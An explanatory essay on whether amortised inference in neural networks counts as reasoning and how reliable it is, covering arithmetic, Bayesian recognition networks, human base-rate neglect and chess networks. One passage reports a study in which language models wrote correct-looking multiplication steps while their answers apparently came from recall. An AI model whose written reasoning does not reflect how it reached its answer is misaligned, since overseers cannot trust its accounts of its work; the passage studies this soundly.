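# Whether amortised inference in neural networks counts as reasoning, and how to assess its reliability

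## Deriving an answer and answering at once

Amortised inference reaches conclusions through a learned mapping from questions to answers. A system, usually a neural network, does most of the computation during training, then answers new questions with little further computation and without working through explicit steps. In derivation, the older and more familiar method, a person or program reaches a conclusion through intermediate steps that someone else can check. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether amortised inference counts as reasoning. How far to trust its answers is a separate question, though discussions of AI often conflate the two.

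A small multiplication shows the contrast. Someone who works out 47 × 83 on paper splits 83 into 80 and 3, multiplies 47 by each part, and adds the two partial products:

47 × 80 = 3,760
47 × 3 = 141
3,760 + 141 = 3,901

Now take a neural network that receives the characters "47 × 83 =" and outputs 3,901, with nothing in between.

The network answers in a fraction of a second, compared with perhaps half a minute on paper, not counting its training, which may have included a great many other products. The written working includes two intermediate results that the network's output lacks, so someone who doubts the 3,901 on paper can go through the lines and find any error. With the network's answer, they can test only the final number, which should end in 1, because 7 × 3 = 21, and be somewhere near 50 × 80 = 4,000, though many wrong numbers would pass both tests.

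The two answers also have different justifications. Anyone who accepts the multiplication table, the rules of addition, and the rule that 47 × (80 + 3) equals 47 × 80 plus 47 × 3 has to accept 3,901. The reason to believe the network's answer is that training adjusted the network until it did well on products like this one, and it has continued to do well since.

The derivation itself contains fast answers, though. The line 47 × 3 = 141 leaves out steps that a more detailed derivation would show (7 × 3 = 21, write 1 and carry 2; 4 × 3 = 12, plus 2 makes 14). *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks multiplication down about this far to teach it to a language model, with separate subtasks for multiplying two digits, adding the carry, extracting a digit and attaching a digit on the left. The breakdown ends at single-digit products such as 7 × 3 = 21, which almost everyone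 recalls rather than derives, and for which the language model also has to rely on the single-digit tables. The whole is a derivation because each small answer is written out and the next one depends on it.

### Networks, tokens and chains of thought

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers. A layer of the network multiplies these numbers by its parameters, adds the results in many combinations, applies a simple operation such as setting negative values to zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are called activations.

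Training sets the parameters. A program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network does well on similar cases, although nobody has written a rule for carrying into it. A forward pass is one run of an input through the layers. In ordinary use, it applies the parameters set during training and doesn't change them.

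A language model is a network that works on text, cut into tokens: words, pieces of words, single digits. A forward pass gives a probability for each token that might come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. For a question x and an output of T tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

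p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Writing T tokens therefore takes T forward passes, as Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, points out.

This makes "at once" a slightly loose expression. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes a typical training task in which the network is given two numbers, a multiplication sign and an equals sign, and has to produce the digits of the product directly, one token per digit. The answer 3,901 then takes four forward passes. A person working on paper adds the tens column first, gets 6 + 4 = 10, and carries the 1 to the hundreds column, where 7 + 1 + 1 = 9. The network has to output the 9 before the tens digit, so whatever does the job of carrying must happen inside the second pass. *Procedural Pretraining* notes the same difficulty in its addition task, where the digits that settle the carries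 come last. A fast answer is therefore one produced without written intermediate steps, whether it takes one forward pass or four.

A network may also work through steps without writing them down. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that had learned to multiply without writing out its work. They found evidence that it stores products of pairs of digits in its activations and retrieves them when it needs them. An intermediate result of this kind is a latent step. It may do the same job as a written step, but people need special tools to read it.

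A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) uses probabilities to distinguish answering directly from writing steps first. A model that answers directly has to get from question x to answer y without intermediate steps, with probability P(y | x). A model that writes steps z first has two easier tasks, P(z | x) and then P(y | x, z). Each step, once written, becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Writing the steps takes longer. At one token per character, the three lines of the derivation above take 33 forward passes, counting the line breaks, while the answer alone takes four.

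A language model that writes out steps still produces each token by a forward pass, so its slow derivation is made up of fast answers. For example, when it has written "47 × 80 =" and continues with 3760, that result is a fast answer, much like the person's 7 × 3 = 21.

A language model could learn to write convincing chains of thought while getting its answers some other way, a problem with no obvious counterpart in the classroom. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes an ideal chain of thought as the textual record of a program's run, and notes that training generally exposes a model to such records but not to the program.

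Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, looked for this in three small language models that had to multiply two-digit numbers by writing partial products and adding them. While a model was writing, they changed one of the partial products by up to 9 and checked whether the sum changed to match. If it did, the model was adding the written numbers; otherwise, they took the answer to come from direct recall. They used these results to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input, and applied it to new cases. In 23.6% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 15.8% for Gemma2-9B, the written lines added up correctly but the probe classified the answer as recalled.

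The shares are rough because the probes were right on 83 to 91% of held-out cases across the study's three tasks, so probe error could account for a good part of the Gemma figure. In most cases these two models did seem to use what they had written, but a correct written derivation does not guarantee that the model's answer came from it.

### Three senses of "inference"

The word "inference" causes trouble here, because different trades use it for different things.

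In logic and in ordinary speech, to infer is to draw a conclusion from premises. For example, from the premises that all Greeks are human and all humans are mortal, we can infer that all Greeks are mortal. The steps from the two partial products to 3,901 are also inference in this sense. Philosophers disagree about what else inference requires, and in particular about whether the person drawing the conclusion must see why it follows.

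Statisticians mostly use "inference" to mean computing probabilities from evidence. Suppose that 1 person in 100 has a disease, and that a test comes out positive for 90% of the ill and 9% of the healthy. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill, of whom 90 test positive, and 9,900 are healthy, of whom 891 test positive. The probability that someone with a positive test is ill is therefore 90 out of 981, or about 9%. That figure is part of the posterior, which is the set of probabilities of the hypotheses given the evidence. The term "amortised inference" uses "inference" in this statistical sense, and it first referred to a formal method of approximating posteriors.

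Engineers use "inference" in an even weaker sense, to mean running a trained model as opposed to training it. When they speak of inference costs and inference hardware, they don't imply that the model draws conclusions from anything.

The network that outputs 3,901 performs inference in the engineer's sense by definition, and would do so even if its answer were wrong. It performs inference in the statistician's sense if the probabilities it assigns to possible answers are close to the correct posterior, which for a multiplication puts all the probability on one number. Whether it draws a conclusion is disputed, and saying that it does "inference" in either of these senses doesn't settle the question.

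### System 1 and System 2

Psychology has a pair of terms, System 1 and System 2, for something like the contrast between fast answers and derivations. Daniel Kahneman, who took the terms from Keith Stanovich and Richard West, explains them in *Of 2 Minds*, a magazine excerpt from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 operates quickly and automatically, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control. It answers 2 + 2, reads an angry woman's mood from a picture, and lets a chess master find strong moves. System 2 gives attention to effortful mental work, such as multiplying 17 by 24, which Kahneman calls "a prototype of slow thinking". Most people see at once that 123 and 12,609 are out of the question, but to reach 408 they have to retrieve the method they learned at school and hold on to intermediate results.

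The terms "System 1" and "System 2" are only a loose guide to machines, although training a network resembles, on an enormous scale, the long practice that turns a chess master's slow work into quick perception. Two surveys of the field can classify the same model in opposite ways. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From System 1 to System 2*, a survey of language models, put ordinary models such as GPT-4 under System 1 and reserve System 2 for models that work through a problem in steps before answering. Roitman, in his practitioner's guide, calls language models, including GPT-4, "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text one token after another. He uses "System 1 models" for a different product, which returns probabilities over a given set of options in one or a few forward passes and writes no text.

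Both usages are defensible. Li and colleagues focus on whether a model works in steps before it answers, while Roitman focuses on whether it generates text token by token at all. The labels combine several properties (speed, effort, awareness and working in sequence), and a writer who applies them to a machine has to choose which to keep. These properties don't reliably occur together in people either. Roitman cites the psychologists Keren and Schul, who object that a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic.

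Effort is the part of the distinction that transfers worst to neural networks. Kahneman observes that when people work out 17 × 24, their pupils widen and their hearts speed up, and that they shouldn't attempt it while turning left into dense traffic. A network shows no comparable signs. Hu and Franke, in *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, start from the fact that a language model performs the same kind of computation on any input. It uses one forward pass to predict the next token, whether the input is "2 + 2 =" or "17 × 24 =".

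The difficulty of a question does not show whether intuition or deliberation answered it. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticises the common assumption, which he calls exclusivity, that intuition cannot produce certain answers, so that a correct answer to a hard question must come from deliberation. Part of his case comes from experiments that Dewey describes in a commentary on the article. Subjects give a first answer under severe time pressure, meant to rule out deliberation, and then get plenty of time to reconsider. If subjects already give the right answer at the first stage, they did not need the second stage to reach it. The same caution applies to networks at least as much as to people.

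*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) treats the parallel as "functional rather than mechanistic", a comparison of behaviour and not of the underlying computation. This seems right, and Roitman makes the same reservation about his own title. Kahneman offered the two systems as useful fictions that describe what people do without explaining how they do it.

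### Two questions

Deciding whether a process is reasoning does not settle whether its results are dependable, or vice versa. The first question is about how the process reaches its conclusion, including whether there are steps, what connects them, and perhaps what the reasoner understands. The second is about how often the results are right, on which kinds of case, and whether anyone can tell when they are wrong.

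A printed table can be perfectly reliable without reasoning. A printer could list all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers in a booklet and have each one checked. Anyone who looked up 47 × 83 would then find 3,901 without reasoning about multiplication.

A system can also reason and still be unreliable. Suppose a pupil understands partial products and can explain why they work, but keeps forgetting to carry. She correctly writes 3,760 and 141, then adds them to get 3,801. It would be odd to deny that she is reasoning, but her answers can't be relied on. Hong and colleagues found something similar in the third of their models, Llama3.1-8B. In 26.2% of cases, the probe indicated that the model was working from the partial products it had written, but its final sum was wrong. Its accuracy on the whole multiplication task was about 35%.

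## How amortised inference works and where its errors come from

In the statistician's sense, amortised inference saves work on Bayes' rule, which combines a prior with evidence to give a posterior. For a hypothesis h and evidence x, the rule is

P(h | x) = P(x | h) · P(h) / Σ P(x | h′) · P(h′)

The prior P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis h before considering the evidence x. For a disease, it is the base rate, the share of people who have it. The likelihood P(x | h) is the probability of seeing x if h is true. The denominator sums over every hypothesis h′ so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

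The disease test in the earlier example was positive for 90% of ill people and 9% of healthy people, so a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 10. If half the people tested are ill, a positive result raises the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, which is a 91% chance of illness. At the earlier base rate of 1%, it raises them from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a 9.2% chance (rounded to 9% earlier).

The sum is easy with two hypotheses, but real problems can have far too many. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, gives the example of a clinician whose patient may have any combination of N conditions, which makes 2^N hypotheses, or more than a billion for 30 conditions. In vision, there are K^N ways to assign N points in an image to K objects, so 100 points and five objects give about 8 × 10^69 hypotheses. Special structure sometimes simplifies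 the sum, but in general nobody can compute it.

Some methods get round this for a single case. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, moves from hypothesis to hypothesis and in the long run visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Each move depends only on how two hypotheses compare, and the denominator cancels out of that comparison. Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, for the one closest to the posterior. Both methods normally start from scratch on every case, like a doctor who works out each diagnosis anew even though many of her patients share symptoms.

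### Training a recognition network

A recognition network takes the evidence x as input and outputs an approximate posterior q(h | x). The search that variational inference would repeat for every case happens once, during training.

Anyone who can simulate the problem can train the network on simulated cases. For the disease test, a program picks a base rate, uses it to decide at random whether a patient is ill, and then draws a test result from the probabilities for an ill or healthy patient. The network receives the base rate and the result, and outputs a probability of illness. The program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the patient's true condition. If the output was 91%, the penalty is 0.09 for a patient who is ill and 2.4 for one who is healthy. Over many patients with the same inputs, the output with the lowest average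 penalty is the share of those patients who are ill, which is the posterior. The trainer therefore never has to calculate a posterior, and can use past patients with known diagnoses instead of simulated ones.

Dasgupta's networks train without outcomes. They need only the product P(x | h) · P(h), which is easy to compute for any one hypothesis. The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q matches the posterior and grows as the two move apart:

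KL(q ‖ P) = Σ q(h | x) · log [q(h | x) / P(h | x)]

The unknown posterior appears in this formula, but Bayes' rule allows a rewriting:

KL(q ‖ P) = Σ q(h | x) · log [q(h | x) / (P(x | h) · P(h))] + log P(x)

Here P(x) is the denominator that is hard to compute. It doesn't depend on q, so a program can lower the divergence by lowering only the first term, which it can estimate by drawing hypotheses from q.

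For a single case, variational inference looks for the settings φ that minimise this divergence. The amortised version looks for one set of network parameters φ that minimises the average divergence over all the training cases:

φ* = argmin_φ E_{x ~ training} [ KL(q_φ(h | x) ‖ P(h | x)) ]

The E stands for an average that gives common cases more weight than rare ones. (Training on simulated outcomes minimises the same kind of average, with q and P swapped in the divergence.) The mix of questions need not match how often things happen in the world. As Dasgupta remarks, a child may ask a series of questions about how squirrels reproduce, which most people rarely observe.

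### A good average and a bad case

Training minimises the average error, so a well-trained network should perform well on average over cases like those in training. It can still give a very bad answer to any particular case.

Suppose that all the training patients come from clinics where between 45% and 55% of those tested are ill. The correct posterior after a positive result then lies between 89% and 92%. A mapping that outputs 91% for every positive result, whatever the base rate, is never wrong by more than two percentage points, and its divergence from the true posterior stays below 0.002. Tests on new patients from the same clinics would confirm that it works. If a health service then uses it to screen the general population, where 1% are ill, it still outputs 91% after a positive result, but the correct posterior is 9.2%. The divergence is now 1.88, about a thousand times larger.

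If every training clinic had a base rate of exactly 50%, a network that applied Bayes' rule and a network that ignored the base rate would get identical scores, so the training objective would not favour either.

Including an occasional unusual case in training doesn't help much. Suppose 999 of 1,000 positive results in training come from clinics with a 50% base rate and one comes from a population with a 1% base rate. The mapping that always outputs 91% has an average divergence of 0.0019, almost all of it from one badly wrong answer. The average would be about the same if every patient came from a clinic with a 45% base rate, where each answer would be off by less than two percentage points, so the average alone doesn't show whether the errors are small and widespread or large and rare.

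An average divergence of 0.0019 means that at most 0.19% of the training cases can have a divergence of 1 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.0019. This bound covers only the proportion of bad cases. It doesn't identify them, and it isn't guaranteed to hold when the mix of cases changes. Coverage tests, which compare stated probabilities with frequencies over many cases, have the same limitation unless the tester deliberately chooses a different mix.

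Training on base rates from 0.1% to 99.9% would fix this error, because someone has thought of the base rate and supplied it as an input. It's harder to do this for a change that nobody anticipated.

### Two gaps

A network's answer can differ from the true posterior for two reasons, which Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) called the approximation gap and the amortisation gap.

The approximation gap is the error that remains even if the network outputs the best distribution in the family it can represent. Suppose that a patient almost certainly has one of two diseases, with equal probability, but not both. A network that outputs an independent probability for each disease can't express this. If it gives each disease 50%, it also implies a 25% chance that the patient has both and a 25% chance of neither. If it instead puts nearly all the probability on one disease, it nearly rules out the other,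 which is just as likely.

The amortisation gap is the further loss from using one learned mapping for all cases. To measure it for a case x, one finds the best member of the family for that case alone, and compares its divergence with that of the network's answer:

total error = KL(best member ‖ P) + [KL(network's answer ‖ P) − KL(best member ‖ P)]

The first term is the approximation gap and the bracketed term is the amortisation gap. In the disease example, one number is enough to express the posterior exactly, so the approximation gap is zero and the whole difference between 91% and 9.2% is due to the amortisation gap.

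More computation on the case at hand can close an amortisation gap, for instance by starting a search from the network's answer, or by drawing samples from that answer and correcting them with importance weighting. More training may also help, but only for the kinds of case included in the training. Closing an approximation gap requires a richer family of outputs.

Dasgupta adds that networks share parameters between cases because their capacity is limited. A network with unlimited capacity would minimise the average error by fitting each training case perfectly, as if it had solved each one separately. When cases share parameters, improving the network's answer to one can worsen its answer to another.

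### People who reuse their answers

People also seem to reuse inferences, though the evidence concerns something simpler than a recognition network. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, showed 146 people a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 if their superior stays loyal. The subjects learned whether some officers had defected and had to judge whether others had.

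Two of the six questions shared a calculation. One asked about a middle-ranking officer, given the behaviour of his two subordinates. The other, the target, asked about the general, given the behaviour of those same subordinates and a second middle-ranking officer. For example, if both subordinates defected, the probability that their superior defected is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. Someone who remembers this figure can use it to judge the general without recalculating it from the subordinates' behaviour.

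Half the subjects answered the simpler question before the target, and half answered it afterwards. Gershman and Goodman put each person's answer to the simpler question into the formula for the target, then compared the result with the person's actual answer to the target. The two correlated when the simpler question came first (r = 0.28), but not when it came later (r = −0.11, which could easily be chance). They found no such correlation for a control question that had the same structure but no simpler part among the other questions. In a second experiment, which measured response times, answering the simpler question first sped people up more on the target than on the control question.

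A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the answers, and storing one result for later use is a very modest form of amortisation. Still, if a method processed every question independently, the order of the questions wouldn't affect its answers.

Reusing an earlier answer can carry its errors into a new one. In Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues' *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (2017), 84 participants imagined a friend who looks at a photo and mentions one object in it, such as a table. They then estimated the probability that the photo also contained an object beginning with C. The question sometimes listed likely examples (a chair, a computer, a curtain) and sometimes unlikely ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe). Every version included any other object beginning with C, so they all asked for the same probability, but likely examples raised the estimates and unlikely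 examples lowered them. The next question, about an object beginning with C or R, never listed any examples. Participants still gave lower estimates if the previous question had listed unlikely examples, but likely examples had no measurable effect on the second answer.

Dasgupta reports, in the thesis and in a 2018 paper, that both biases carried over in a follow-up with 80 participants. The examples moved the first answer up by about 14 points or down by about 15, and the second answer by about 5 points in the same direction. Answers correlated with the earlier ones at 0.41 when the two questions shared a letter, but only at 0.15 when the second question was about T or R, with no letter in common. If people had simply stayed near the last number they gave, the effect would have been equally strong in both conditions.

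The participants also had to remember three digits during one of the two questions, which should leave them less capacity to think of examples. The carry-over was stronger when they had to remember the digits during the first question. Dasgupta takes this as a sign that they stored their estimate for C as a summary, rather than the individual objects they had thought of. A summary of a few examples keeps more of the bias, whereas a short list of remembered objects would have less influence once participants thought of new ones.

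A third experiment, with 100 participants, found only weak evidence that people limit their reuse of earlier answers to similar scenes. After a question about a photo with a sink, participants moved on to a photo with a counter, where much the same objects are likely, or to one with a sidewalk, where they aren't. The bias from likely examples carried over to similar scenes and not measurably to dissimilar ones, but the difference between the two fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The bias from unlikely examples didn't carry over to either.

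### Base-rate neglect and conservatism

The mapping that outputs 91% at every base rate ignores the base rate, a mistake that psychologists know well in people. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky that Dasgupta describes, subjects read about Jack, a careful man of 45 who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and judged how likely he was to be an engineer. Some were told that Jack came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The average answers under the two conditions were 50% and 55%. The odds should have differed by a factor of 5.4, however strong the description was as evidence. If subjects answered 50% when told there were 30 engineers, they should have answered 84% when told there were 70.

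Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. In other experiments, people made the opposite mistake. Ward Edwards and his students told subjects the proportions of red and blue poker chips in two kinds of bag, drew chips from one bag, and asked which kind it was. The subjects revised their judgments too little in response to the chips, which Edwards called conservatism.

One formula covers both errors:

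log posterior odds = α_P · log prior odds + α_L · log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets both α_P, the weight on the prior, and α_L, the weight on the likelihood, to 1. A low α_P means base-rate neglect, and a low α_L means conservatism. When a test for a disease with a 1% base rate comes back positive, the estimated probability of disease is 9.2% if α_P is 1, 50% if it is 0.5, and 91% if it is 0. The mapping trained on base rates near 50% also gives 91%.

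In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) proposed that people make these errors because they, too, rely on a learned mapping with limited capacity. Their model is a small network that takes the prior, the likelihood and the data as inputs and outputs a posterior. The network is too small to approximate the posterior well for every input, so it under-reacts to both the prior and the evidence, especially to whichever was less informative in the problems it was trained on. On this account, someone used to similar base rates and varied evidence would learn to rely on the evidence, and would neglect the base rate when it mattered. Someone used to varied base rates and weak evidence would neglect the evidence instead.

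The learned-inference theory is attractive because it explains two opposite errors by one mechanism. It also doesn't require feedback, since the network can train on the joint probabilities alone. Many rival theories do require it, because they hold that people choose a rule of thumb for each situation by finding out which works. But people can say how likely it is that a newly invented machine could turn a rose into a blackbird, even though they will never get feedback on that question.

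The theory also predicts that changing the mix of questions will change the error. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this in a new experiment and found they could control both kinds of under-reaction by changing the mix. This is the best evidence for their account, because a fixed tendency to neglect base rates or evidence would not vary with the mix.

Other results are less decisive. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research suggesting that people tend to give too little weight to both the prior and the likelihood, and that this varies with the person and the situation. A small network would behave like this, but so would many other systems. *The Bayesian Sampler* explains, without a learned mapping, why people avoid probabilities near 0 and 1. It proposes that people imagine a limited number of cases and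 combine the count with a prior. Someone who imagines ten patients, all of them ill, might then report 92% rather than 100%.

This is only partly a rival explanation because, as Dasgupta points out, avoiding extremes and under-reacting to evidence lead to the same predictions only if all the hypotheses start out equally likely. The question was still open at the end of 2022, when Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues wrote in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* that no cohesive theory of base-rate neglect had enough empirical support to account for longer-term and real-world beliefs. Whether or not people work this way, limited capacity and a skewed mix of questions are enough to produce such errors in a network.

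### Direct and amortised optimisation

The same choice between computing now and relying on earlier computation arises when the task is to find a good action or text rather than a posterior. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge calls the two approaches direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser searches for the best answer when the problem arrives, as a chess program does when it explores possible continuations. An amortised optimiser uses a learned mapping from problems to solutions. Its training examples can come from people, a search, or a model's own written steps.

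One commenter on the post expressed the difference in two formulas, where L is a penalty for bad answers and D is a dataset of problems and solutions:

direct: g(x) = argmin_y L(y)
amortised: g(x) = f_φ*(x), where φ* = argmin_φ E_{(x, y) ~ D} [ L(y, f_φ(x)) ]

Direct inference minimises an objective over possible answers to the current problem, whereas amortised inference minimises over the network's parameters and finishes before the network receives the problem.

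A second commenter gave an example from language models. Developers often train a separate network, a reward model, to score texts by how much people would like them. They can have a language model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimisation and takes a lot of computation per question. Or they can use the scores to train the language model until its first answer tends to score well.

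According to Millidge, a chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing time, whereas an amortised player needs millions of games. With unlimited computing power, direct search would find the best solution, while an amortised learner would arrive at the best possible model of its dataset. He therefore argues that asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 with the solution to an unsolved problem can't work even in principle. The internet contains no such book, so a perfect model of the internet would produce what people today imagine it might contain.

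That argument applies to a network trained to imitate a fixed collection of text. Another commenter objected that developers can also use computing power to generate new training data, as in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things out and trains on the results. The dataset may then include whatever solutions a direct search would have found.

Millidge also expects amortised systems to be safer, because their behaviour should stay close to what they did in training. The commenters found this the weakest part of the post. One wrote that almost any behaviour counts as modelling some distribution, so the label is little help in predicting how a system will generalise. Another asked how anyone could predict errors on unfamiliar cases from trends measured on familiar ones. The disease example supports these doubts. The mapping that outputs 91% fails in the general population because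 it stays close to its earlier behaviour.

The most important objection for reasoning is that amortised optimisation might itself produce a network that searches, if searching is the best way to get the right answers. Millidge accepts this possibility but thinks that current designs make a powerful search inside one forward pass difficult, because the number of layers is fixed and nothing loops back. One commenter replied that nobody really knows what kind of architecture a search requires. Another pointed out that a language model does have a loop, through the tokens it writes. Knowing how a network was trained is therefore not enough to tell what kind of process it uses to answer.

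Many systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, uses networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and a search that starts from these fast answers and corrects them. Millidge thinks people do much the same, acting on habit when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and planning when the task is new and they have the energy.

### A world model and an inference network

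In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Yoshua Bengio and his student Edward Hu argue that a reasoning system should keep its knowledge separate from its method of answering. They describe reasoning as using knowledge to answer questions, which requires a world model and an inference machine that finds answers compatible with it. In their example of Go, the world model is the rules, which fit on a page, but a neural network needs to be very large to play like a champion. On this view, amortised inference is a component of reasoning and not a substitute for it.

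Bengio and Hu propose that the world model and the inference network differ in size. The world model has to fit real data, and if it is too large for the data available, it will also fit chance patterns. The inference network can be as large as the available computing power allows, because its training examples don't have to come from the world. A program can generate unlimited questions and check the network's answers against the world model. Ordinary language models use one network for both jobs, and Bengio and Hu think this causes some of their failures on new kinds of cases.

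In the disease example, the world model consists of three numbers: 90%, 9% and the base rate. When the service starts screening the general population, someone changes only the base rate, from 50% to 1%. If the inference network has trained on invented patients at every base rate, it can handle the new number. If it hasn't, anyone can still detect the error by putting the three numbers into Bayes' rule, which gives 9.2%.

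The proposal does not remove the dependence on an average. The inference network will still do best on the questions its trainers thought to generate, and it can agree perfectly with a world model that is wrong. Bengio and Hu also expected that making language models larger would not solve their reliability problems, and cited a contest in which larger models did worse on certain tasks. Those results date from 2023 or earlier and are weak evidence about current models. The argument for separation doesn't depend on them, since it's easier to correct one number in an explicit model than to find where a large network has encoded it.

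### Learning from a whole dataset at once

Usually, someone who wants to predict a disease from patient records trains a new model on those records. A prior-fitted network skips this training. It takes all the records, their correct diagnoses, and a new patient's record as input, and outputs a prediction for that patient. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this for tables of data.

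The training follows the same recipe as before, but each training case is now a whole dataset. A program generates a great many artificial datasets from a prior (hence the name), hides some of the answers, and adjusts the network to predict them. In the notation of Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, the network f with parameters γ minimises

E_tasks E_(x, y, D) [ L(y, f_γ(x, D)) ]

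where D is the dataset for a task, and x and y are a new case and its answer.

This turns some distribution shifts into ordinary inputs. If 1% of the patients in the records are ill, the network can estimate the base rate from them, whereas a mapping fixed at 50% could not adjust. But this only works if the artificial datasets included diseases as rare as this one. The average is now over datasets instead of patients, and a good average still doesn't guarantee a good result on any particular dataset.

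The network can also take in only a limited amount of data at once. Mittal and colleagues deal with this by letting it answer in several steps. The network receives its current answer and a small batch of the data, outputs a better answer, and repeats this with another batch. During training, it learns only to make the next answer better than the last. They call this method iterative amortised inference. It lies between the two kinds of optimisation that Millidge describes, because the system does some work on the case at hand but each step is a learned mapping.

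They tested it on image classification, among other tasks. In each task, the program shuffled the labels, so the network had to work out from the examples which label went with which kind of picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the version that predicts answers directly from the data had an error rate of 43.0% after one step, 13.3% after five and 12.3% after ten. A network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing improved less with extra steps, its error rate falling from 31.9% to 24.2%.

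More steps did not always help, although Mittal and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. In one test, the network had to put variables in causal order for systems whose parameters differed from those in training. Its error fell from 0.51 to 0.33 after five steps, then rose to 0.61 after ten. A different version of the method, which computes the settings of a simple classifier from the data alone, did slightly worse on ImageNet after ten steps than after one, and its error rate was over 90% both times.

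Even the successes are hard to attribute to thinking for longer. Each batch holds at most 100 examples, so a network that takes ten steps can also receive up to ten times as much data as a network that takes one. A reader can inspect the answer after each step, but it is only a revised prediction. Unlike the 3,760 in a written multiplication, it has no rule for checking how it led to the next answer.

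## Training a network to skip the steps

AlphaGo's search corrects its networks' fast answers. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, also trains the network on those corrections, so that its next fast answer is closer to what the search would find. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) applied the general method to the board game Hex and named it expert iteration, with the slow search as the expert and the network as its apprentice.

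Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, set out AlphaGo Zero's loop formally. The network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of the result. A tree search then explores possible continuations, using p to choose which moves to look at and v to judge the positions it reaches. It returns improved probabilities π for the moves in the original position. The program picks a move from π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

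(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

The first term pulls the estimate v towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. In the next round the search starts from a better network, so it can find better moves, which become the new training targets.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that the first move loses a knight four moves later, and returns 15%, 80% and 5%. The second term is then 1.15, and would be 0.61 if the network had output the search's probabilities. After enough training on positions like this, the network favours the second move at once. The search lowered the first move's probability because it found a particular sequence that loses a knight, but the training target contains only the resulting probabilities.

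The idea is older than deep learning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 scored positions with a weighted sum of features. It searched a move and a reply ahead for the best score it could secure, then adjusted the weights so that the sum for the current position would give that score without the search.

Tsilivis and colleagues call this internalisation. In their strict definition, a fast system internalises a slow one if it gives the same output for every possible input, in less time. Their weaker definition, which fits practice better, requires only that the two systems' average errors on some mix of cases differ by no more than a small amount ε. This requirement is very weak. If the slow system is wrong on 10% of cases and the fast one on a different 10%, their average errors are equal, so they meet it even though they disagree on 20% of cases.

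### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tried to put as much of a chess engine's search as possible into a network. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one engine about 8,864 days. They then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict which of 128 bands between 0% and 100% each estimate fell into.

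To choose a move, a program runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted value. The program never examines the opponent's replies. Other researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a chess network's layers, so "without search" describes the program around the network. Memorising positions would not help the network much, because almost every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data. In one test, only 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzles began from a position in the training set.

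| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, position values only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

These are Elo ratings, so the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. By the usual formula, AlphaZero's move probabilities alone would take about 2% of the points against the full program. Searching during play made that much difference even though expert iteration had already trained the probabilities on the results of search over 44 million games. Ruoss and colleagues' network would take about 9% of the points against the engine used to train it.

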